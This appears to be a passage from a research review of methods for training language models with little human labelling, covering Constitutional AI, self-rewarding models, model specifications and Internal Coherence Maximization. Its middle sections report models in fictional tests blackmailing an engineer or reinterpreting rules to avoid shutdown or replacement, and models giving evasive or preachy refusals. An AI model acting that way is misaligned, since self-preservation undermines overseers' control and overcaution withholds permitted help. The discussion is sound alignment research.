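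The 42,496 prompts carry no labels, but crowdworkers wrote every one of them to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. The collection therefore supplies information about where harmful answers are likely. The model would have had far less to correct if it had revised its answers to everyday questions instead.

People also read the results and changed the method. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the assistant became harsh towards users, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to provoking prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and three of the 16 comparison principles now warn against answers that are preachy, accusatory or condescending. Nobody had listed this failure in advance, so someone had to notice it in the outputs and describe it before the judge could penalise it.

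Constitutional AI used a written target and no human labels of harm in training, but the researchers still relied on such labels in development and testing. They used a reward model trained on these labels to measure whether more revisions helped and whether the critiques were necessary. Crowdworkers made 8,135 further comparisons to test the finished models for harmlessness.

### Whether models find their own errors

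The critiques contributed little. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models scored worse on harmlessness, but large models scored almost the same. The critiques were also often inaccurate. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision already replaced the assistant's tips with advice against stealing. In the third critique, the model said the assistant should point out that theft is illegal, though the second revision already did. In the fourth, it objected that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, so it left that out of the last revision.

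The revisions were generally less harmful even when the critique was wrong. The request to remove harmful content was probably enough by itself, since a large model can recognise advice on shoplifting without a detailed explanation.

Mistakes in reasoning are harder to catch because the wording may not reveal them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error, and found that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that stronger models have already eliminated the shallow errors, so the ones they still make are harder to fix. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But if this explanation is right, making models better won't by itself make self-critique reliable, because the errors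 that remain will tend to be those the model's own review misses.

Other evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reviews studies in which unaided correction worked with neutral prompts and no randomness in word choice, and others in which models could not reliably tell which of their earlier answers was better. According to the title of a paper cited in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), models "cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location".

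Constitutional AI works partly because people have already done much of the detecting, which leaves the model to do the correcting. Its provoking prompts make a harmful answer likely, and several of its critique requests ask for the "specific ways" in which the answer is harmful without first asking whether it is. The model can still judge an answer harmless, since some requests do ask "whether", and two of the worked critiques approve of the original answer. But if nobody suspects a failure, nobody will design prompts to provoke it or write a critique request that mentions it.

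### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model as both assistant and judge, so that the judge could improve along with the assistant. They started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on two sets of human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations:

- 3,200 human-written answers that annotators had ranked as the best for their prompt, to teach it to follow instructions
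- 1,630 examples of judging an answer, to teach it to give scores

Yuan and colleagues made the judging examples by having a model trained on the first set score human-written answers out of five and explain each score. They kept a judgment only if it agreed with the annotators' ranking, so human labels determined which examples entered the training data.

In the self-rewarding loop that follows, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair, and the model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

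| | Fine-tuned on human answers only | With judging examples added | After one self-rewarding round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of two answers | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | not reported | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Writing, humanities and other tasks (out of 10) | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

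The win rate doubled over the two rounds without any new human labels, and the later models also did better in the researchers' own blind comparisons. Part of the gain may come from length, since the average answer became 2.3 times as long and judges tend to favour longer answers.

Most of the improvement in judging came from people. Yuan and colleagues tried an earlier paper's prompt, which describes five grades of answer, before settling on their own, which awards one point for each of five qualities. The model fine-tuned on human answers agreed with human rankings 26.6% of the time with the earlier prompt and 65.1% with the new one. So changing the prompt added 38.5 points, the 1,630 judging examples added 13.6, and two rounds of self-training added 3.0. Yuan and colleagues compared the prompts on the same human-ranked test examples they used to report the later results.

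The training also used other models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts from examples in the human data. Yuan and colleagues decided when to stop training by having Anthropic's Claude 2 compare checkpoints every 200 steps. They had the prompts written in advance to save time, and found in a check of 30 cases that their own models could also write them.

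When the loop ran without the human-ranked judging examples, the model gave most answers a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The model still improved on its starting point, but fell far behind the version trained with those examples.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that such loops soon stop improving because they train the model to answer but not to judge. The researchers therefore had the model judge its own judgments as well. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics by scoring each step of a solution, again starting from filtered and annotated examples. The original experiment provides no evidence about safety, because Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation to future work.

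### How developers now train on constitutions and specifications

Developers have since published much longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is free for anyone to reuse. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss model Apertus follows principles its developers derived from Swiss constitutional values.

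Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trains Claude on model-written documents about its constitution, then on conversations with answers that follow the constitution, and then by reinforcement learning in varied situations. They developed these methods after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They attribute the misbehavior mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, whereas the tests had the models act on their own with software tools.

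The researchers' most efficient training set contains conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. They divide the constitution into sections, and Claude drafts a scenario for a section and then improves it. Claude answers the user under extra instructions that encourage it to follow the constitution. Finally, it rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. This step resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI.

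Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test cases. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, but without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Unlike in 2022, having the model review its own answer accounted for most of the reduction. Training on 30 million tokens in which the model resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced the rate only to 15%.

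Kutasov and colleagues don't count the human labels behind this pipeline, but information from people enters it in several places. People wrote the constitution and the extra instructions, and Claude had already been trained on human feedback. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 to write the data partly because they knew from testing that Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They also compared many versions of the data by their scores on the blackmail test and two similar ones. To limit their reliance on these tests, they looked for training data unlike them and checked the models on a broader automated assessment, where the advice data also performed best.

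The advice contains no examples of an AI system choosing whether to blackmail someone, yet it changed what the model did in that position. This is better evidence about unknown failures than a high score on familiar prompts would be. But the researchers already knew about this failure and could measure it, and they acknowledge that harmful behaviour could remain in situations their tests don't cover.

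Deliberative alignment is another way to train on written rules. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, each training prompt is labeled with a category of danger, and each category has a written policy. A strong reasoning model receives the prompt and the policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer, and another model trains on both. Nobody states the right answer to a prompt, but the category label determines which rules apply, and choosing those rules can be most of the difficulty in a hard case.

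### Whether principles replace labels

One view is that replacing thousands of labels with a few readable lines is a gain. The 16 comparison principles in Constitutional AI come to about 350 words, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels. Those labels often stay private, and nobody could summarise them if they were published. People outside the company can read the principles, argue about them and even help write them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen for example to be representative, selects the principles.

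Principles are also easier to change than labels. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the less harmful answer, and they often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Correcting this under RLHF would mean collecting new labels, while under Constitutional AI it means writing a few new sentences. In the 2022 results, crowdworkers preferred the constitutional model to one trained on human labels of harm. But those labels came from the earlier period, and the new testers were told to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones. The constitutional model may therefore have done better partly because its principles more closely matched the testers' instructions.

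In the main version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a base model that had not been trained on human feedback. It relied on worked examples and on what people had written in its training text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* makes the same point about where a model gets its sense of what a word like "harmful" covers. The objection that a judge's understanding of the principles comes from earlier human feedback, so the labels have only moved to a previous stage of training, is therefore not literally true of this judge. It does apply to the critiques and revisions, which came from an RLHF model, to the judge that reasoned in writing, and to current pipelines in which a finished assistant such as Claude writes and revises the data.

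Experiments that vary the principles show how much the judge model has already learned about harm. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness of revised answers, although drawing on all 16 made the reward model more robust than using one. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) tried a single principle, roughly that the assistant should do what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model was quite well aligned and recognised harm better than an RLHF model did, but that specific principles gave better control over particular behaviours. Such a vague principle contains hardly any information about what is harmful, so the judge must have learned most of that beforehand.

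A constitution's wording still matters where a model's existing values leave room for change. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics questions under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already high and barely changed. Scores for patient autonomy and justice changed the most, and no constitution raised the scores for every principle.

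Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents discussing one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred affordable art and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the fine-tuning conversations were identical, only the written explanations can account for the difference.

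The same group then compared three specifications with the same five rules, using fictional tests in which a model could do harm to avoid being replaced. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third replaced the reasons with detailed subrules, keeping the total length the same. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful behaviour. Models given only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. So a written specification can itself provide a good deal of supervision, and it provides more when people also explain why they want something.

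A specification cannot settle every case. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that telling a model to be both helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it, and that the model learns some weighting of the two during training that nobody wrote down. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested such conflicts with more than 300,000 questions that set one principle against another. They found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specification, and models from different developers prioritized different values. Something other than the text decides the answer in such cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the principles to laws, which courts have to interpret. ICM has been proposed as a way to judge whether answers follow a constitution,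 but its labels would also depend on how the model already understands the constitution's words.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of principles. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites work suggesting that many of the gains from AI feedback come from using a judge much stronger than the model being trained. If so, the method partly passes on the judge's own training, including its human labels, to the other model. The starting model also matters. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that an attempt at Constitutional AI with the small model Llama 3-8B ended in model collapse, a breakdown caused by training on model-written data.

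A judge trained on earlier feedback can also fail on a new kind of problem. When Kutasov and colleagues built training data to stop the blackmail, they tried selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic was using for RLHF. This worked even less well than telling a model to check that the assistant did not misbehave when tempted, a method that had reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They believe that the reward model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

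## Internal Coherence Maximization: a model that labels its own training data

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) takes a base model and a set of unlabelled examples, searches for the labels that fit together best according to the model, and then trains the model on those labels. Unlike the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, it doesn't start from answers that people have ranked.

### Scoring a set of labels

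Wen and colleagues turn each task into claims that are either true or false. A maths item consists of a problem, a proposed solution and the unfinished sentence "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". When the task is to compare two responses, the claim is "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B".

ICM favours labels that the model can predict from one another. To test one label, the algorithm leaves it out, puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the mutual predictability of the whole set D:

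P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. P(D) is never positive, and it is close to 0 when the model is confident of every label.

Labels can also be predictable for a useless reason. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will expect the next one to be "True" as well. A second term, I(D), therefore counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other under a simple rule, such as "two different answers to one question cannot both be true". The full score is

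U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

They illustrate mutual predictability with four statements about lying and hacking unit tests, which means making a program pass its automatic checks without doing its job. The version here uses invented wording and probabilities to show the arithmetic. Its statements, in order, are "Lying to users is harmful", "Lying to users is harmless", "Hacking unit tests is harmful" and "Hacking unit tests is harmless".

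| Labels | Meaning | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | Both are harmful | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, False, True | Only lying is harmful | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| False, True, False, True | Both are harmless | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | None | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |

The first three sets of labels are all logically consistent. The model picks "Both are harmful" because it has learned from people's writing that those who object to lying usually object to cheating on tests too. A model trained on text by people who admired cheating on tests might pick "Only lying is harmful" instead.

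Labelling everything true loses only because of its two contradictions, which the formula counts once in each direction. If the repetition raised each probability from 0.9 to 0.95, this set of labels would score −14.3 and win. The penalty is therefore weak when α is 50. This fits with what Wen and colleagues observed when maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

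### Searching for the best set

A dataset of 2,000 claims has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to check, so ICM uses a search inspired by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

1. Choose eight examples at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another example, which may already have a label. The search prefers unlabelled examples that share a question with labelled ones.
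3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable in view of the current set.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the score before and after. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).
6. Return to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n. The algorithm has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 at the first step, and a 21% chance at step 1,000.

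The repair in step 4 lets the search undo early mistakes. In an example from the first version of the paper by Wen and colleagues, the current set marks both "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true, and the search then draws "5 + 5 = 10". Marking the new claim true would create a contradiction and might lead to rejection. The algorithm instead compares keeping "5 + 5 = 8" as true and marking "5 + 5 = 10" as false with doing the reverse. The second option is much more predictable to a model that has learned arithmetic.

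### Accuracy on the benchmarks

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training or prompting on human-supplied labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model for GSM8K, a set of maths problems. They used the 70-billion-parameter base model for TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and Alpaca, which contains pairs of assistant responses that people have compared.

| Task | Base model with no examples | ICM labels | Labels from people or an answer key |
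|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca (accuracy, %) | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on the first two tasks. It also beat CCS by at least 10 points on all three, even though the researchers used the test labels to pick CCS's best layer and sign.

On Alpaca, ICM outperformed rather noisy human labels. Each training pair had one annotator's opinion, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's labels therefore agreed with the majority better than single annotators' labels did, and collecting four opinions per training pair might have closed the gap. When the task was to identify a blogger's gender from blog posts, ICM reached about 80% and human annotators 60%. This is stronger evidence that ICM can exceed human judgment, because a blogger's gender doesn't depend on what annotators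 think.

### Training a chat assistant

The basic algorithm has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt, which is impractical for long conversations, so for a chat assistant Wen and colleagues replaced the long prompt with fine-tuning. The base model first labels every example by itself. The researchers then split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to relabel the remaining part. They do this for each part, merge the new labels, and repeat. When labels contradict each other, they keep the one in which the model is most confident and change the rest to fit.

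They used this variant with the Claude 4 Sonnet base model to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then trained one reward model on those labels and another on production-quality human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, and graded both assistants with the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus. The ICM assistant learned faster and scored about the same on average. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding.

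The researchers also tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With 5,000 pairs, ICM's average accuracy was 69% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% on Claude 4 Sonnet. This was 15.2% higher than training on 512 human labels for Haiku and 6% higher for Sonnet, which is useful where labels cost much more than unlabelled pairs.

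Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM did slightly better on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. On two hard test sets, where most of the reward models were close to guessing, the Sonnet model trained on the human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues explain that ICM can't take a model beyond what it can already do, whereas a model can learn from good labels.

This counts slightly against the hope that ICM will become more useful as models improve, since human labels had the advantage on the stronger model. ICM had also done better in an earlier experiment with Haiku, where its assistant won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. But the human labels in these tests were good, and ICM is meant for tasks where people can't supply them. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels on those tasks once models are broadly superhuman.

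### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama learns equally well from any labels of the same accuracy. They took the correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels worked substantially better on every task. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports a similar comparison using survey answers from different countries and political groups. ICM's labels outperformed equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight points.

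Wen and colleagues suspect that their labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern that the model already rates as plausible. This makes the mistakes less confusing as training data but harder to correct, because systematic errors don't cancel out over many examples as random ones tend to.

The random starting labels matter little. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, starting from eight correct labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from random ones, with slightly less variation between runs. Starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search's repeated steps, which can gradually correct a few bad initial labels.

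Removing the contradiction rules made TruthfulQA results moderately worse, and on Alpaca it made the search almost always end with the same label on every claim. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that the rules mainly prevent this uniform labelling. Roger, one of their co-authors, later became more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing the published results.

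### What people supplied

The ICM score doesn't use ground-truth labels, except on TruthfulQA, where the contradiction rule uses them to group the answers to each question. But people shaped the task in several ways before the search began.

The task sentence is the most important. "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" names the property that the labels should track, and a different sentence would lead to different labels for the same pairs. A commenter on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, who was trying to replicate the method, thought that this wording and the consistency rules contributed more to its success than mutual predictability did. Later users of ICM also write such sentences. For moral judgments, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses templates that include "What I did was clearly wrong"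 and "This Response is a reasonable exemption".

The rules also work only if the dataset contains several answers to the same question and records which question each one answers. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the GSM8K rule as requiring the same label for solutions with the same final number, and allowing at most one final number per problem to be right. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem, with the answers 40, 50, 50 and 60. Without the rule, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. With it, there are four (all false, only 40 true, both 50s true, or only 60 true), so the rule removes two of the four bits of uncertainty without anyone solving the problem.

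For comparisons, the dataset contains each pair of responses twice, once with the claim that A is better and once with the claim that B is better. Exactly one of the two must be true, so half of all the claims are true whichever responses people prefer. This guarantees the class balance that CCS needed labels to obtain. This pairing doesn't help with a question such as whether a single piece of code is malicious, which has no natural opposite in the data.

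Wen and colleagues may have used a little information from labels to choose some settings. They started from eight examples because starting from none gave nearly random accuracy, and starting with random labels on the whole dataset often trapped the search. They could only have measured that accuracy by checking against labels. However, choosing among a few starting sizes uses very few bits of information, and eight worked on several tasks.

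They were more careful with α, which they lowered to 20 or 30 when the search was too slow, without looking at any validation data. A large α slows the search because each new label adds a negative term to P. When α is 50, even a label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3, unless it makes other labels easier to predict. At step 1,000, the search would accept such a label about 2% of the time. With α at 20, the score would fall by 2.1, and the search would accept the label about 19% of the time.

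The evaluation relied on human judgment. The production reward model that graded the two Claude assistants presumably learned much of what it rewards from human preferences. It didn't train the ICM assistant, so it didn't leak supervision into that assistant's training, but "about the same on average" means only that the two assistants matched an existing standard about equally well. A flaw that the reward model also misses would not lower either assistant's score.

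### Checks for leaked answers

Wen and colleagues did more than most researchers do to rule out direct use of the labels. They ran the algorithm on a copy of the data without labels and repeated the experiment on different datasets. One co-author also replicated the findings independently, using separate code and the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model.

Llama's pretraining text may still have included the benchmark answers, and Wen and colleagues could not search it to check. They give three reasons to worry less: they had changed GSM8K and TruthfulQA into a true-or-false format, the Llama models scored near chance without examples, and the data for the Claude assistant were not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text.

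The near-chance scores are weak evidence against memorisation. The same 70-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on TruthfulQA without examples reached 91% with ICM, so the lower score reflects the base model's trouble with the format rather than a lack of knowledge. A model could have memorised facts from a benchmark and still score 60% until it was shown how to answer. The Claude data are a better control, and ICM did well on them, though it trailed human labels on the hardest parts.

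### The poems about the sun

ICM fails when the desired property is not what the model understands by the task sentence. Wen and colleagues used pairs of poems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, filtered so that only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". They preferred the poems about the sun, but the prompt asked only for the better poem and didn't mention this preference. ICM, using Llama 70B, therefore did no better than chance.

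The sun rule is coherent. A model that saw many labels following it could probably spot the pattern and predict the rest, so the correct labels might well have scored highly. But many other sets of labels are coherent too, and nothing directs the search to this one. The search starts from eight random labels and then follows the model's predictions, which reflect what people usually praise in a poem. Llama would presumably have found the right labels easily if the researchers, who alone knew the rule, had added a short phrase about mentioning the sun to the task sentence.

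An unsupervised method may also pick up a more prominent concept than the one named in the prompt. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened with most of the unsupervised methods it tested. The tests included a relative of ICM that needs less compute.

For alignment, the sun stands for anything people want that the model doesn't associate with the words they use. A developer might ask for "harmless" responses and care about a kind of harm that hardly anyone has written about. ICM could still label responses with that harm correctly if the model groups it with familiar harms, but the search receives no information that the developer cares about it.

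### Pretraining text as the source of the supervision

ICM can recover the concepts "correct", "helpful" or "harmful" without labels because people have used these words in a vast amount of text, often next to an example and a reason. The base model has learned from that text which judgments go together, and ICM uses this knowledge to label new examples.

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to all of them together when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM uses a close variant, in which the model predicts each label from all the others.

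In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for each food separately, at 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, with a score of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74 against −2.51 for each of the others. A search for coherence can therefore return a set of views that often occur together in text, even if the set is false or each view in it is a minority view.

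Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee on accuracy that is tightest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces the right answers. Such methods should therefore work where human writing is a good guide to the answer and fail where that writing is systematically wrong.

Research on moral judgments supports the view that pretraining text supplies the standard for ICM's labels. Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four base models and reached at least 81% accuracy on Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. On another benchmark, ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the answers used to score this second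 benchmark. High accuracy there means the models had absorbed moral opinions like the annotators', but it doesn't show that those opinions are right.

A third result in the same paper is less convincing. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. The error rate was 4.1% with ICM, compared with about 12% for the base models and 10% for chat models. But the desired answer is always to affirm the right, so marking every statement "True" would give a perfect score, and ICM without contradiction rules tends to give every statement the same label. The low error rate may therefore partly reflect this known weakness.

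Mahbub and colleagues looked at whose views the text represents. They had ICM infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions, then gave a chat model those answers as examples. The chat model's accuracy averaged 71.7%, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, it averaged 81.9% with ICM's examples and 81.0% with real answers. The results varied widely between countries. ICM's examples clearly improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse.

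The researchers then added human answers for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries on which ICM had done worst. They divided the questions into four parts and, for each part, supplied the real survey answer to the question the model was least certain about. Accuracy on Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random.

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that ICM works least well for groups that appear rarely in pretraining text. Nigeria fits this explanation, but Britain hardly does, and they did not measure how much text the model had seen about each country. They also needed survey answers to identify the three countries where ICM did badly. Someone using ICM on a group without survey data would see only a coherent set of opinions. The model's uncertainty could show which questions to ask, but not whether the group's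 other answers were right.

### Principles and checks that people still provide

Wen, Ankner and colleagues write in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary on Anthropic's research blog, that ICM "does not obviate the need for human input", such as a task description or a constitution, because it gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" proposes using ICM within Constitutional AI. People would write each principle, and ICM would label which of two responses follows it better. A reward model trained on those labels would then provide the reward for training the assistant. People would no longer need to compare individual responses, even for helpfulness, where the original Constitutional AI still used human comparisons.

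People would also have to check that the model interprets each principle as they intended. ICM's score can't show this, because a consistent misreading of "harmless" may be just as predictable as the right one. To find a misreading, someone has to look at responses that would get different labels under the two interpretations and decide which label is correct. Wen and colleagues suggest that models could help with this, for example by writing critiques for human evaluators.

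## Simple baselines and reproduction attempts for Internal Coherence Maximization

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi, Roger and colleagues reported that much simpler methods do almost as well as Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) on the benchmarks that ICM's developers used. These methods skip ICM's search for labels that predict one another. The group also tried and failed to reproduce the published ICM results.

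### Four simple methods

The methods show a base model the same true-or-false claims as ICM and compare the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". They differ in what else the model sees and what happens to its answers.

- Random labels: the prompt contains a few example claims, half labelled "True" and half "False" at random. The labels say nothing about the right answers, but the examples show the model what kind of claim to expect and how to reply.
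- Enforced consistency: the model scores every claim about a question, and the method overrules the answers that contradict its most confident one. If four solutions to a maths problem give 40, 50, 50 and 60, and the model is surest about one of the 50s, the method marks both 50s true and the other two false.
- Bootstrapping: the model labels some claims unaided, and these predictions become the examples in the prompt for labelling other claims. In the main version, the unaided predictions go into prompts with 8 examples, and the resulting predictions go into prompts with 128.
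- Confident bootstrapping: the same, except that from each batch of 512 predictions the method keeps only the 64 most confident "True" answers and the 64 most confident "False" ones.

The table shows how far two of the methods closed the gap between an unaided base model and one given true labels. The ranges show the variation across datasets.

| Method | Prompting with examples | Fine-tuning on the model's resulting predictions |
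|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The help a model needed to approach its accuracy with true labels depended on the dataset. On Alpaca, where the model judges which of two responses is better, one randomly labelled example brought it within a point of prompting with true labels. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, four randomly labelled examples added about 10 points, but accuracy then levelled off at about 61%. With true labels, accuracy kept rising, reaching about 68% with 16 examples. The model needed at least two rounds of bootstrapping to make much progress towards that figure.

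Fine-tuning on the model's unaided answers, after enforcing consistency, almost matched fine-tuning on true labels for both of these datasets, but not for TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. There, random labels added about 13 points, and each round of bootstrapping brought the model closer to the result with true labels. Keeping only confident predictions helped in the first round because the model's confident answers were much more accurate than its average answer. After further rounds, this method was hardly better than ordinary bootstrapping.

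### What this implies about the benchmarks

Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so the accuracy they add can't come from supervision. The model could already judge many of the claims and mainly needed examples of the format. True labels also show the format, so much of the accuracy they add on these benchmarks doesn't depend on the labels being true.

Matching training on true labels is therefore a weaker result than it sounds, since on Alpaca a prompt with one meaningless label nearly does the same. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap to a few thousand true labels is not a very high bar, and that researchers need harder datasets, such as ones where people hold salient but mistaken beliefs. The result suggests that a model can do without people's labels on these tasks, which doesn't refute ICM's claim, but that the elaborate search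 accounts for less of ICM's performance.

The simple methods still receive the same human help as ICM, through the task sentences and the grouping of claims by question. The prompts also contain equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples, which suits roughly balanced datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues describe their conditions as idealised partly for this reason, and they later tested the methods on less convenient data.

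### Whether the search for predictable labels is needed

The revised ICM paper came out in the same month as the baseline study and does not discuss it. In that version, Wen and colleagues still attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability, while Shrivastava and colleagues found that bootstrapping and consistency were the most useful parts.

The two positions overlap because bootstrapping also produces labels that fit together. Each new label is the model's prediction from earlier ones, so it tends to agree with them. Qiu and colleagues formalize this by giving each set of labels a weight of 2^(βχ), where χ is its coherence score. When β is 1, a method picks sets in proportion to their probability, and when β is large, it almost always picks the most coherent one. They show that simple bootstrapping approximates the case where β is near 1. On this account, bootstrapping finds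 a reasonably coherent set while ICM searches for one of the most coherent, and the baseline results suggest that the extra search improves performance little on these benchmarks.

Coherence can still matter. Mahbub and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones. With the less coherent labels as examples, a chat model predicted survey answers from different countries no better than it did with no examples. This seems to conflict with the large benefit from random labels. A likely explanation is that a chat model can already answer in the required format, while a base model has to learn it from the examples. Mahbub and colleagues did not compare ICM with bootstrapping, so their result supports using coherent labels but not any particular way of finding them.

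Roger also tried the idea on probes, looking for labels that a probe trained on some of the examples could predict for the rest. This seemed to work very well at first, often performing nearly as well as a probe trained on true labels, but CCS did about as well on the same data. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that both methods try to divide the activations into two widely separated groups, which is evidently enough on easy datasets.

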